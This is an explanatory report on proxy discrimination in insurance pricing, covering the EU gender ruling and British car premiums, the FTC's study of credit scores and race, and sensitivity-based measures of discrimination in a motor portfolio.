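On 1 March 2011, the court ruled in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) on the basis of the directive's purpose, without deciding who was right about the statistics. The legislature had set out to treat men and women equally in insurance, and an exception with no end date worked against that aim. The court therefore found Article 5(2) incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and gave governments until 21 December 2012 to comply. The UK government was disappointed and expected a largely negative effect on consumers, but the judgment was binding, so the government amended its Equality Act.

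### What insurers may still use

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain how to follow the ruling. Only new contracts must comply. A contract counts as new if the customer accepted the offer after the deadline, even if the insurer made the offer before it. A policy that renews automatically does not count as new.

The Commission reads Article 5(1) as banning price differences that result from the use of gender, much like the requirement that p(x, 0) = p(x, 1). Insurers may still collect gender and use it to set reserves, buy reinsurance, monitor their customer mix and aim advertising at men or women. This reading seems to allow the discrimination-free price, which requires gender to fit the model but not to quote a price.

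The guidelines are looser than the equation in one respect, because they allow two applicants with identical answers to pay different prices. Insurers may charge a woman with a family history of breast cancer an extra premium that they don't charge a man with the same history, since that history is much more informative about her risk than about his. The Commission justifies this by physiological differences between the sexes.

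Pricing on other variables correlated with gender may be indirect discrimination, which an insurer can justify if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. The Commission applies this to insurers by allowing such factors "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". For example, a motor insurer may price by the size of a car's engine, even if men drive more powerful cars, but not by the size or weight of the driver.

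The test determines whether a variable may enter the model but not how much it may add to the price. Smoking in the health portfolio would pass easily because it raises claims for both women and men, yet nearly 60% of the smoking surcharge arose because smoking was a proxy for gender. *Gender and insurance* (2011), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, similarly uses engine size to show that gender risk can return to prices through a permitted factor. Regulators could ban every correlated factor or make insurers compensate one another for the mix of customers they attract, but such restrictions are costly.

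Occupation is a harder case than engine size. In slides for Irish actuaries, the lawyer Grennan (2012) asked whether nursing justifies a lower car premium or is merely a proxy for gender. Nursing is a risk factor in its own right if nurses drive more carefully than other women, but not if they look careful only because most of them are women.

### A German insurer's prices with gender removed

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, simulated the ban's effect on German car insurance using 2011 prices, so their results do not show what insurers did after it took effect. Their data came from one insurer's compulsory liability policies, covering about 24,600 men and 13,100 women who were the only drivers of their cars. They first tried to predict accidents from the insurer's rating factors, but very few had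 a detectable effect, probably because there was too little claims data. They then predicted premiums instead, assuming the insurer had based them on a sound model of cost.

Gender affected premiums mainly among the youngest and oldest drivers. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than women with the same car, mileage, region and claims record. Between 26 and 65, men and women paid roughly the same. Among drivers aged 71 to 75, women paid €37 more than men.

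Aseervatham and colleagues then compared two ways of removing gender. One was to drop it and refit the model, which they expected insurers to do because it predicts better. The other was Pope and Sydnor's averaging method. The two methods gave almost identical premiums for drivers in the middle of the age range but different ones for young and old drivers. The difference was largest for young women, who would pay noticeably less if insurers dropped gender than under averaging, because other variables would preserve part of their old discount. Engine power is probably one of these variables, since men aged 21 to 25 drove cars averaging 78 kilowatts and women of that age 59.

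Dropping gender reduced the model's adjusted R², the share of variation in premiums it explains, adjusted for the number of inputs, only from 0.839 to 0.836. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that other variables took over gender's role. But drivers under 26 made up only about 4% of the sample, and gender barely affected prices for the large majority aged 26 to 65, so dropping it would have reduced the fit little even if no other variable had replaced it.

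They also simulated claims with a single proxy and varied its correlation with gender. At a correlation of 0.6, dropping gender left about 30% of gender's own effect in the gap between men's and women's prices. The formula for Δ explains why the share is this size. The proxy's coefficient absorbs β · Cov(x, s) / Var(x), and the average difference in x between the two groups is Cov(x, s) / Var(s). Multiplying them gives

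β · Cov(x, s)² / (Var(x) · Var(s)) = β · r²,

where r is the correlation between the proxy and gender. A correlation of 0.6 therefore lets through 36% of the effect, close to the simulated figure. In the health portfolio, smoking and gender have a correlation of 0.48, so 23% gets through. The strongest correlation in the German data was 0.31, between engine power and gender among drivers aged 21 to 25, and in a model of that age group engine power alone would let through about 9%. With several proxies, r² becomes the R² of a regression of gender on all of them, which rises with each variable that an insurer adds. Insurers can also strengthen the effect without new data by letting the price of engine power or mileage vary with age.

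The study probably understates the proxy effect because Aseervatham and colleagues weight men's and women's prices by the share of each gender within each age group, whereas the discrimination-free price uses the same weights for every customer. Women made up 35% of the whole sample but about 62% of those aged 21 to 25. For these drivers, the common price is €80 below the old men's price with the age group's own weights, but only €45 below with the weights of the whole sample. The €35 difference is a discount for belonging to a mostly female age group, so age acts as a proxy for gender in the study's benchmark.

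### British premiums before and after the ban

Most of the British figures come from price comparison websites. Uswitch (2013) compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers before and after the ban began. The gap between men's and women's premiums fell from 14% to 2%, as women's premiums rose by 8% and men's fell by 6%. Premiums for women aged 17 and 18 rose by 50%.

The gap then returned. PassMeFast's *Car Insurance for Women and the Gender Gap* gives figures from the comparison site Confused.com for three dates between 2011 and 2017, and Confused.com's own *Price index* (2026) gives its latest figures. Insurance Times' *"Carmageddon" yet to emerge ahead of EU Gender Directive* gives MoneySupermarket's averages for men and women from just before the ban, and *Men pay 27% more for car insurance despite EU gender rules* gives Comparethemarket's averages.

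| Site | Date | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused.com | December 2011 | | | £121 |
| Confused.com | March 2013 | | | £27 |
| Confused.com | June 2017 | | | £121 |
| Confused.com | second quarter of 2026 | £772 | £631 | £141 (22%) |
| MoneySupermarket | late 2012 | £536 | £425 | £111 (26%) |
| Comparethemarket | January 2013 | £592 | £494 | £98 (20%) |
| Comparethemarket | June to August 2017 | £821 | £649 | £172 (27%) |

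The sites' figures differ for the first months of the ban. According to Comparethemarket, men still paid 20% more than women in January 2013, while Uswitch put the gap at 2%. The figures all show men paying considerably more by 2017, and Confused.com's show that they still do.

These averages cover everyone who asked for a quote, so they don't adjust for differences between men and women in cars, mileage, convictions and claims. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, the head of the comparison site Quotezone says that customers with the title Mr often get higher quotes, not because of their title or gender but possibly because of differences in occupation, mileage, and claims or conviction history.

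Other changes affected prices around the same time. Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen (2016), in *More for less?*, point out that Britain reformed its law on personal injury claims in April 2013 to cut legal costs and fraud. According to MoneySupermarket's figures, premiums were already falling before the ban, by 10.6% over the previous year. If men's policies carried more of the injury costs, a fall in those costs could narrow the gap between men's and women's premiums even without the ban.

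The backofmind blog post *sheilas wheels within sheilas wheels* attributes the wider gap to better pricing. According to the post, insurers had relied on gender as an easy shortcut, and once they lost it they paid more attention to mileage, claims, convictions and occupation, which turned out to separate men from women even more. This can explain why the gap came back but not, by itself, why it would grow beyond its old size. A well-fitted price that includes gender already charges men, on average, what they cost to insure. More detailed data changes which men pay more, but not the men's average. After the ban, better data should push that average back up towards men's average cost, but not normally past it. A wider gap would need some other cause, such as a change in what men and women cost to insure, or men having been undercharged before the ban.

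Using proxies for gender would also bring back the old gap between men's and women's premiums. Men's premiums rise towards the cost of insuring men whether insurers measure driving better or guess gender better, so average premiums can't show which of these happened.

### Occupation as a substitute for gender

Soon after the ban, an index of British premiums published by the AA, a motoring organisation, suggested that insurers were putting more weight on occupation. InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance* quotes the director of AA Insurance as saying that the ban had made insurers reassess age, occupation, postcode and car model. This raised the suspicion that job titles had become a proxy for gender.

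The credit rating agency Fitch disagreed, arguing in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* that occupation reveals driving habits and lifestyle. It pointed to a 2011 Confused.com survey in which harbour pilots, who are mostly men, got lower quotes than state-enrolled nurses, who are mostly women. Owners of mobile discos paid the most, which makes sense because they drive late at night, when fatal accidents are most frequent.

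The survey supports Fitch's claim that insurers had good reasons to use occupation before the ban. It can't show how they used it afterwards, because in 2011 they could still set prices by gender directly and didn't need a substitute. A better test would compare quotes for mostly male and mostly female jobs before and after December 2012, keeping everything else about the driver the same. If occupation had become a proxy, the price gap between those jobs would have widened, most of all among young drivers, whose prices had depended most on gender.

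Whatever part occupation played, premiums for women aged 17 to 22 still rose by about 12% in the AA's figures, while those for men of the same age hardly changed. Forecasts had been higher, up to 25% in the British government's assessment.

### Black boxes and "Drive Like a Girl"

Telematics measures risk more directly than a job title does. A box in the car records speed, braking and driving style, and the insurer uses the record to set the price. If the record captured everything about driving that gender used to stand in for, men and women with the same record would have the same expected cost, and any remaining gap in their average prices would reflect how they drive. A less complete record would measure some of the risk but also act as a proxy for gender.

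Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* describes how marketing changed along with the technology. Before the ban, the British brand Sheilas' Wheels offered women cheaper cover. Afterwards, a new brand called Drive Like a Girl accepted drivers of any gender who would install a black box, and explained that its name referred to a safer, smoother style of driving.

The Commission's guidelines allow this kind of advertising. If most of a brand's customers are women and women cost less to insure, the brand can quote a lower price to everyone who applies. Gender appears in none of its formulas, but the customer's choice of brand acts as a proxy for gender that no audit of a model would find. Irish law was stricter than the guidelines. Grennan warned in his slides that an advertisement for "cheap insurance for ladies" could be an offence, and then asked about "more subtle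 techniques".

HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies Post Implementation Review* (2019) found that the growth of telematics had given insurers new ways to measure risk, so the ban's effect could not be judged from the prices that men and women paid. The Treasury had little data and relied mostly on interviews with trade bodies, insurers and comparison sites. It concluded that insurers were highly unlikely to be using gender to price individual policies, and recommended keeping the rule. That conclusion covers only the direct use of gender, because the review did not measure how far other inputs stood in for it.

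A more recent complaint concerns charges that have little to do with risk models. In November 2026, the campaign group Fair by Design claimed that women pay more on average because they use costly monthly payments and take out uncompetitive household policies (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Fair by Design exposes insurance's 'women poverty premium'*). Banning gender as a rating factor does not remove a surcharge for paying monthly, since the surcharge applies to everyone who pays that way.

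### The insurers' case and the replies

Insurers objected that the ban makes low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones. The Association of British Insurers (ABI, 2010) published research in which Oxera argued that gender improves the accuracy of prices, and that consumers would bear the cost of losing it. Young women and older men would pay more for car insurance, while young men and older women would pay less. In the German prices, a woman aged 21 to 25 would pay €49 a year more with her age group's weights and €84 more with those of the whole sample.

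Supporters of the ban can accept these figures because the Commission objected on moral grounds. Public opinion gives this objection some support. According to Aseervatham and colleagues, a survey by Schmeiser, Stoermer and Wagner found that people in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Switzerland generally accept different premiums for different risks, but that gender and age are among the factors they accept least.

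A second objection is that a ban raises the average price as well as changing what men and women each pay. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) argues that a unisex premium is likely to be higher than the average of the separate premiums it replaces. Oxera had earlier found this pattern in car insurance in Belgium and the Netherlands. It suggested that the causes were the cost of changing prices and computer systems, and uncertainty about which customers an insurer would attract. Both should fade as insurers gain experience. British firms told the Treasury that the costs were high at first but no longer significant, although they couldn't separate the effect of the ban from other changes in regulation.

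The third objection is adverse selection. When everyone pays the same, low-risk people find insurance poor value and leave, so the average cost of insuring those who remain rises, and so does the price. The danger depends on how easily people can leave. German drivers must buy liability insurance, so a young woman who finds her premium too high can avoid it only by giving up her car, whereas nobody has to buy an annuity or a life policy. Some economists doubt that adverse selection happens even where insurance is voluntary. Hemenway argued in 1990 that the opposite is equally likely, because cautious people may both buy more cover and claim less, and in 2004 Siegelman called adverse selection "an exaggerated threat".

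## Credit scores in American car insurance: the Federal Trade Commission's 2007 test

British prices after the 2012 ban could not show whether insurers had become better at measuring driving or at guessing gender. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, tried to separate the equivalent effects for race and credit history in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study Congress had ordered in 2003.

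### A credit score that predicts claims

A credit-based insurance score is a number, calculated from a customer's credit report, that insurers use to predict claims rather than missed premium payments. Late payments, court judgments, balances near the credit limit and recent applications for credit usually lower it, and older accounts raise it. To build a score, a developer matches old policies whose claims are known with each customer's credit report from the start of the policy, then finds the credit variables that best predict the claims. Race is not an input, and American car insurers don't record it, so the score satisfies fairness through unawareness.

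Fair Isaac, the company known for the FICO credit score, introduced a credit-based score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. By 2007 the fifteen largest car insurers all used such scores. Competition encouraged this, because an insurer that predicts costs better can find customers its rivals overcharge and offer them a lower price.

The FTC found that credit scores predict how much drivers cost insurers. In property damage liability cover, which pays for damage the driver does to other people's property, the tenth of drivers with the lowest scores cost insurers 1.7 times as much as the tenth with the highest, after allowing for age, driving record and other standard factors. The low scorers claimed more often, but their claims were hardly larger. Insurers can still tell little about any one driver from a score. In collision cover, which pays for the customer's own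 car, even the lowest tenth made only about 12 claims a year per 100 cars, compared with about 5 for the highest tenth.

### How the FTC found out customers' race

The policy data came from five insurers with 27% of the American market and covered 1.4 million policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The FTC got data on race from the Social Security Administration, which asks applicants for a Social Security card about their race. To save money, the FTC sought this data only for a sample of 400,000 policies, including every policy with a claim, and obtained usable answers for about 298,000 people.

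More than half of those people had answered only before 1981, when the form offered just "White", "Black" and "Other". The FTC used data on about 91,500 people who had answered both that form and the later one to estimate how likely each "White" or "Other" respondent was to be Hispanic or Asian, based on their surname, birthplace, gender and census block. It then counted each of these respondents fractionally in every group they might belong to, the weighting that Chen, Kallus and colleagues later preferred.

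The data did not include personal income, so the FTC used the median income of the customer's neighbourhood instead. The sample also had too few minority customers. African Americans owned 4.3% of the cars in it, compared with 8.4% nationally, so the FTC weighted the data to match national car ownership.

### Scores and predicted cost by group

Many of the premiums in the data predated the use of credit scores, so the FTC compared predicted claim costs instead of prices. It predicted each customer's claims with and without the score for four types of coverage, then added up the results. The method makes the average change in predicted cost across all customers zero.

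| Group | Median score, as a percentile of all customers | Share whose predicted cost rises when scores are used | Average change in predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 23rd | 64% | +10.0% |
| Hispanics | 32nd | 53% | +4.2% |
| Asians | 52nd | 34% | −4.9% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | 54th | 38% | −1.6% |

About 26% of African Americans were in the lowest tenth of scores and only 3% were in the highest. Differences in age, gender and neighbourhood income explain little of this. Adjusting for them raises the African American median only from the 23rd percentile to the 27th.

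The fall for Asians is surprising because their scores are close to average. It happened because adding the score made the model rely less on two other signs of risk that are common among Asian customers, a short time with the insurer and a low liability limit. Adding an input can therefore help a group by reducing the weight on another input that counted against it.

### The proxy test, step by step

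If the score worked only as a proxy for race, it would not predict claims among people of the same race. To test this, the FTC let the score's effect differ by group in its model. Claims costs fell as scores rose within every racial and ethnic group, for all four types of coverage, though the results for minorities were uneven because the data included fewer of them.

The score could still be a partial proxy for group membership, but only where claims costs differ between groups after allowing for the other rating factors. The first column of figures below shows that difference for African Americans before the score is added to the model. The FTC then fitted each model that included the score twice, once without race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income and once with them. Under omitted-variable bias, the fall in the score's effect when these variables are added measures how much of that effect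 came from the score acting as a proxy for them.

| Type of cover | African Americans' claims cost relative to whites' | Lowest tenth of scores relative to highest, race and income left out | The same, race and income included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability | 1.01 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Bodily injury liability | 1.48 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 1.43 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive (theft, fire, hail) | 1.63 | 1.95 | 1.74 |

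In property damage cover, African Americans and whites cost insurers the same, so the score had almost no racial difference in claim costs to stand in for, and controlling for race did not reduce its effect. The effect fell most in comprehensive cover, but the FTC advised caution about that result. Its measure of local risk came from property damage claims and captured theft poorly, so race was probably a proxy for living in areas with more car theft.

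To turn these changes into an effect on each group, the FTC predicted every customer's cost again, using the score's effect from the models that included race and income but leaving out the effects of race and income. It then scaled the predictions to match total claims. This resembles Pope and Sydnor's repair, applied to one variable. Using scores now raised African Americans' predicted cost by 8.9% instead of 10.0%, and Hispanics' by 3.5% instead of 4.2%. Proxying therefore accounts for about 11% of the score's effect on African Americans and 17% of its effect on Hispanics.

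The proxy part is small because a low score is weak evidence of race. The group shares imply that African Americans make up about 22% of drivers in the lowest tenth of scores and 2.5% in the highest, and Hispanics about 15% and 4%. In collision cover, drivers in each group cost about a quarter more than whites with the same score. This difference in mix would overstate the cost of the lowest tenth relative to the highest by 7% or 8%. The measured figure was 5%, probably because location and other factors already accounted for some of the difference. In the health portfolio, smoking was much stronger evidence of gender than a low credit score is of race.

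For other rating factors, a similar or larger share of the effect came from proxying. The FTC's measure of local risk raised Hispanics' predicted cost by 3.3%, but by only 2.2% once the models included race and income, so a third of its effect on them came from acting as a proxy for those characteristics.

### A large gap that is mostly not proxying

The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 test found that credit scores mostly do not act as a stand-in for race in car insurance pricing, even though they correlate strongly with race and raise the predicted cost of insuring African Americans by a tenth.

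The clearest evidence comes from scores that the FTC built itself, using 15 variables chosen from 180 in credit records. It built one version using only the records of non-Hispanic whites, so no variable could gain weight by predicting race. This version predicted claims about as well as the ordinary one, and the distribution of African Americans and Hispanics across its scores was almost the same. Many of the variables concerned late payments and similar credit problems, which predict claims among whites and are much more common among African Americans. On one such variable, 44% of African Americans had a negative record, compared with 15.5% of whites.

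Another version of the model penalised variables that predicted race. It contained no direct measure of late payment, and the share of African Americans in the lowest tenth of scores fell from 27% to 14%, but it predicted claims far less well. The FTC found no model that narrowed the gap without losing accuracy, though it did not rule out that one could exist.

Claims data also support the insurers' case. Under the premiums in the data, most of which probably did not reflect scores, insurers paid out 80 cents in claims per dollar of premium from African Americans and 62 cents per dollar from whites. Judged by cost alone, African Americans as a group were paying too little relative to whites, and using scores would have moved prices closer to cost. This does not settle whether they ought to pay more, since the same argument would have justified charging young men more than young women in Europe.

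Commentators drew opposite lessons from the study. Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007) presented it as confirmation that African American and Hispanic drivers pay more because of credit scores. *FTC Report on Credit Scores in Insurance* (2007), a post on the blog Credit Slips, concluded that the scores were capturing something other than race. The two readings are compatible because the first concerns the full 10.0% gap and the second concerns the 8.9% that remains once the proxy effect is removed. Objecting to that remainder, which is nearly all of the gap, requires a fairness standard that compares groups or an argument that pricing on credit history is unfair.

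### What the test cannot see

Nobody has established why credit history predicts claims, and the test does not explain it because it takes the score as given. Insurers say that people who are careful with money are careful drivers. According to Kiviat's 2019 study of the public hearings, which *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) summarises, consumer representatives replied that scores predict who files a claim after an accident rather than who has one. On that view, people with low scores file more claims because they have less money, and policymakers were reluctant to make people pay more for being poor. This can explain only part of the pattern, since the lowest scorers also cost insurers more in liability cover, where the injured party usually starts the claim.

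The FTC could test only one explanation, that people with low scores can't afford to maintain their cars. If so, scores should matter less for new cars. Drivers in the lowest tenth of scores cost 1.81 times as much as those in the highest tenth among the oldest cars and 1.68 times as much among the newest, so maintenance can't be the main reason. Consumer Federation of America (2007) and other critics argued that if insurers didn't have to demonstrate a connection, they could price on any characteristic, even hair colour. That would work only if hair colour predicted claims, but the complaint has force if low scores come largely from poverty. The median income of a neighbourhood hides most differences between individuals, so a test that relies on it could easily miss a score that stands in for personal income.

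Errors in the race data probably made the FTC's published figure for the proxy share somewhat too low, especially for Hispanics, since the old form had no category for them. Imprecise labels make the groups' claims look more alike, which shrinks the measured proxy effect. The estimated effect did shrink when the FTC used only the racial make-up of each customer's census block. The problem has become more pressing as some insurance regulators start to accept race inferred from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines what happens when auditors put such guesses into a regression as if they were facts.

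### The dissent over the insurers' data

The commissioners approved the report by four votes to one. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) objected that the policy data came from an industry-sponsored study and that some of the participating firms had refused to share theirs. The agency could have compelled insurers to hand over records, as it had done with 99 oil companies in a recent inquiry into petrol prices. She also pointed to missing information about how insurers placed customers in price tiers, and thought the true proxy effect might be larger.

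Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, replied that the insurers had vouched for the data in writing and risked prosecution if their assurances were false. The insurers didn't know their customers' race, so they could not have chosen records to produce a particular racial result. A separate database of claims from most major insurers showed the same link between scores and claims. Studies by the Texas Department of Insurance, which had used its legal powers to obtain the data, also found this link, as well as lower scores among African Americans and Hispanics.

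These replies largely answer the charge of manipulation, but the claims database and Texas findings they cite don't include a repeat of the proxy-effect test, so the figures of 11% and 17% still rest on data from five insurers. Somewhat reassuringly, the proxy effect barely changed when the FTC dropped the national weights or replaced the score with Fair Isaac's. Leibowitz (2007) voted for the report and, in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, accepted that it countered the idea that scores are mainly a proxy for race, but called the results "no cause for celebration".

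### State bans on credit scores

American states regulate insurance and have differed on whether car insurers may use credit information. By 2006, Hawaii had banned it by statute, while California and Massachusetts kept it out through their control of rates. Most other states allowed it with limits, such as a rule against raising a premium solely because of credit.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes moves by regulators in Washington State to restrict or ban credit scores on the ground that they may be proxies for race and socioeconomic status. A Texas bill would stop insurers from using the scores to price, underwrite or tier personal car and home policies from January 2028, Santiago (2026) reported in December in *Texas bill would kill credit scores in personal insurance pricing*.

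Banning credit scores would remove far more than their effect as a proxy for race. On the 2007 figures, a ban would undo the whole 10.0% average increase in predicted cost for African Americans, including the 8.9 percentage points that reflect differences in credit history. It would also raise predicted cost for the 59% of customers whom scores had helped, including 36% of African Americans.

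## A motor insurer that records ethnicity but does not price on it

The FTC had to get customers' race from Social Security records, but *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a motor insurer that records ethnicity. The insurer, an unnamed large multinational, asks customers their ethnicity when it sells a policy. It uses the answers to monitor and report how far its cover reaches each group, but does not use them to set prices.

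The data covers one year of comprehensive motor policies from around the turn of the century. To protect the insurer, Lindholm and colleagues replaced the names of the five ethnic groups with randomly assigned numbers.

| Group | Policy-years | Claims | Claims per 100 policy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,317 | 5,223 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 3,925 | 965 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 14,363 | 3,354 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 20,240 | 5,249 | 25.9 |
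| 5 | 112,667 | 26,817 | 23.8 |
| All | 165,511 | 41,608 | 25.1 |

Group 1 makes up 9% of the portfolio and claims about 1.5 times as often as the others. Because of this higher claim rate, an insurer's model can predict claims more accurately by inferring who belongs to the group.

Lindholm and colleagues trained a neural network to predict claims per year from ethnicity and 18 permitted variables, including the driver's age and gender, the vehicle and the location. They did not treat gender as protected here. The "prices" they compare are predicted claim rates, so they test what the unawareness rule would produce on this data, not the premiums the insurer charged.

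### Two measures

The first measure, demographic unfairness, is the share of the variation in prices that lies between the groups' average prices:

UF = Var(E[p(X) | D]) / Var(p(X)).

It is zero when every group pays the same on average. This condition is slightly weaker than demographic parity, because groups with equal averages can still have different spreads of prices.

The second measure is for proxy discrimination, and it takes three steps to calculate. An analyst first works out what each customer would cost as a member of each group, which gives five full-information prices μ(x, d) per driver. A price avoids proxy discrimination if it equals a fixed charge plus a weighted sum of those five, with the same weights for every customer. The weights can't be negative or add up to more than 1. The analyst then finds the price of this kind that is closest to the actual price, and compares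 the remaining gap with the variation in the actual price:

PD = min E[(p(X) − c − Σ v(d) · μ(X, d))²] / Var(p(X)),

where the minimum is over the fixed charge c and the weights v(d). The discrimination-free price always scores zero. So does a flat price, which can't stand in for anything.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate both measures with a small example. A permitted characteristic X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a customer with characteristic X has probability X of belonging to the protected group (D = 1). Expected cost is 1/2 + X + D. An insurer that can't see D replaces it with its expected value, X, and charges 1/2 + 2X. Half of the slope comes from X's own effect on the customer's risk, and the other half comes from using X to predict group membership.

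X averages 2/3 in the protected group and 1/3 among other customers, so the groups' average prices are 1.83 and 1.17. The variance between the two averages is 1/9 and the variance of all prices is 1/3, so UF is 1/3.

For the second measure, the two full-information prices are 1/2 + X and 3/2 + X. No weighted sum of them can rise faster than X, so the closest price that avoids proxy discrimination is 1 + X. The gap between the insurer's price and this one, X − 1/2, has variance 1/12, a quarter of the variance of the insurer's prices, so PD is 1/4. Because the measure compares squared amounts, a proxy that supplies half of the slope scores a quarter.

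The price 1 + X has a PD of zero, but its UF is still 1/3. Switching to it halves the difference between the groups' average prices, from 0.67 to 0.33. UF stays the same because the spread of all prices also halves, and UF is the ratio of the two. An auditor who reported only UF would miss the improvement.

PD has its own weakness, which is that it can be high even without proxying. Lindholm and colleagues consider an insurer that charges 3X, which brings in the same total as 1/2 + 2X but charges customers with a high X more. Its PD is 4/9, and they call the extra discrimination gratuitous because it doesn't improve predictions. But PD would still be 4/9 if X revealed nothing about D, because 3X rises faster than cost in either case. So if a price has not been fitted to claims, a high PD can reflect an ordinary overcharge. PD isolates proxying only when the price being tested is the unawareness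 price.

### Results for the portfolio

| Price | Demographic unfairness | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Unawareness | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

The full-information price has the highest proxy score because it uses ethnicity directly, and the measure doesn't distinguish direct use from proxying. Leaving ethnicity out cuts demographic unfairness by 28%. Removing the proxy effects as well cuts it by a further 17%. The remaining 0.0533 comes from group differences in permitted characteristics, such as age or type of car, that predict claims for everyone.

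On both measures, proxying accounts for a small part of the price differences. Lindholm and colleagues say this is consistent with modern motor insurance, where factors such as the vehicle and the driver's age themselves strongly affect claims.

### Young drivers in group 1

A single figure for the whole portfolio averages over many drivers for whom ethnicity barely matters. When Lindholm and colleagues split the drivers by age, UF reached about 0.3 at around age 20, under both the unawareness price and the discrimination-free price, and levelled off at about 0.05 after age 40.

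They then calculated PD separately for each age within each group. It was highest in group 1, with a sharp peak at around age 20, and declined with age in every group. These scores are useful for comparing sets of drivers with each other, but they are not comparable with the total of 0.00277, because the calculation divides each score by the price variation within its own set. That variation is usually smaller than in the whole portfolio, which raises the scores.

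The gap between a driver's unawareness price and the closest price free of proxying avoids this problem because it is measured in claims per year. The gaps were largest among drivers aged 20 to 40 in group 1, where some reached 0.06. These are substantial overcharges, since the average driver in the portfolio makes 0.25 claims a year. The gaps shrink towards zero after age 60.

The gap depends only on the permitted characteristics, so a driver from group 5 who gives the same answers as a young driver from group 1 pays the same excess. Every group contains drivers who overpay and drivers who underpay. Proxying harms group 1 because more of its members have the characteristics that the model associates with group 1.

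Lindholm and colleagues also calculated individual gaps for demographic unfairness. The benchmark ranks drivers by price within their ethnic group, then gives each driver the price at that rank in a distribution common to all groups. The median driver in group 1 would therefore pay the same as the median driver in group 5. Compared with this benchmark, drivers in group 1 overpay at every age, by up to 0.12 claims a year between ages 20 and 50. But an insurer needs to know a driver's ethnicity to find their rank, so charging the benchmark price would be direct discrimination.

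### Which variables carry ethnicity

Lindholm and colleagues next divided the proxy score among the 18 variables, measuring in two ways how much of the variation in drivers' gaps each variable explains. The first takes the variable alone, averages the gap at each of its values, and measures how much the averages differ. The second measures how much of the variation would be left unexplained if an analyst knew every variable except that one.

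The variable they call covariate 17 ranked first when they examined each variable alone. It has five levels, and 17.1% of group 1 is at level 3, compared with at most 1.8% of any other group. Given the group sizes, about two thirds of the customers at level 3 belong to group 1, which makes up 9% of the portfolio. The model therefore treats a customer at level 3 largely as a member of group 1, and the overcharges of up to 0.06 occur at this level. Level 3 contains only about 2% of all customers, which is another reason the total score is low.

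Age had only a moderate effect on both rankings, although the proxy effect is concentrated among young policyholders. Age determines how much group membership matters to the price, but other variables predict group membership better.

The two rankings differ on some variables because the variables overlap and interact. To get a single set of shares that adds up to the total score, Lindholm and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It adds variables one at a time, records how much each addition changes the explained variation, and averages the changes over all possible orders. Covariate 17 again had the largest share. Covariates 11 and 18 had negative shares, which Lindholm and colleagues interpret as evidence that they reduce proxy discrimination. They suggest that these two variables may lie between ethnicity and claims,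 so that including them leaves less for other variables to proxy.

The negative shares are weak evidence for this. Under the paper's formula, learning one more variable can never reduce the explained variation, so an exact share can't be below zero. The negative figures must come from approximation, because Lindholm and colleagues estimated the shares with a neural network instead of calculating all 262,144 subsets of the 18 variables exactly. The shares also describe a fixed set of prices, so they aren't direct evidence of what would happen if the insurer dropped a variable and refitted the model.

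### Deleting every correlated variable

The suggested mechanism is sound, although the negative shares don't establish it. If permitted variables carry information about ethnicity into the price, an insurer could follow a common proposal and delete every variable correlated with ethnicity. If the remaining variables are independent of ethnicity, any price based on them scores zero on demographic unfairness, and an unawareness price also scores zero on proxy discrimination.

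Correlation with ethnicity is a poor guide to harm. Huang and Hooker point out that being able to predict a protected attribute from permitted variables shows only that proxy discrimination is possible, not how much it affects a given price. Even a close correlation does no harm if ethnicity itself makes no difference to expected cost.

Deleting some of the correlated variables can also increase proxying. Suppose an insurer covers two equally large groups. Drivers who go out at night average 0.40 claims a year and everyone else 0.20, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 80% of drivers go out at night, compared with 20% in group B. The insurer also knows each driver's mobile network, which has no effect on claims, but 90% of group A and 10% of group B use one network.

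With both night driving and mobile network in the model, the price depends only on night driving, and there is no proxy discrimination. If the insurer deletes night driving because it is correlated with group, the mobile network begins to predict claims, because it predicts group and group predicts night driving. Customers of the first network then pay 0.348 and the others 0.252. A member of group A on the first network who never drives at night pays 0.348 instead of 0.20. PD rises from 0 to 1, its maximum, because the entire price difference comes from guessing the group. Demographic unfairness falls in one respect, because the gap between the groups' average prices narrows from 0.12 to 0.08, so an auditor who looked only at averages would call the deletion an improvement.

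The insurer could also delete the mobile network, but it would then have to check combinations of variables as well as single ones. If young people in group A drive hatchbacks and older ones drive saloons, while group B does the opposite, neither age nor car type alone reveals the group, but the two together reveal it completely.

In the real portfolio, this process would probably leave very little to price on. An insurer with no variables left would charge everyone for 0.25 claims a year. Drivers in group 1, who make 0.36, would pay much less than they cost, and the other groups together would pay about 4% more than they cost. Young and old drivers would also pay the same, and careful drivers in every group would subsidise reckless ones. Someone who objects to any average price difference between ethnic groups might accept that. If the objection is to proxying, the discrimination-free price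 removes it and keeps all 18 variables. Calculating that price requires records of ethnicity, as does finding out which variables to delete.

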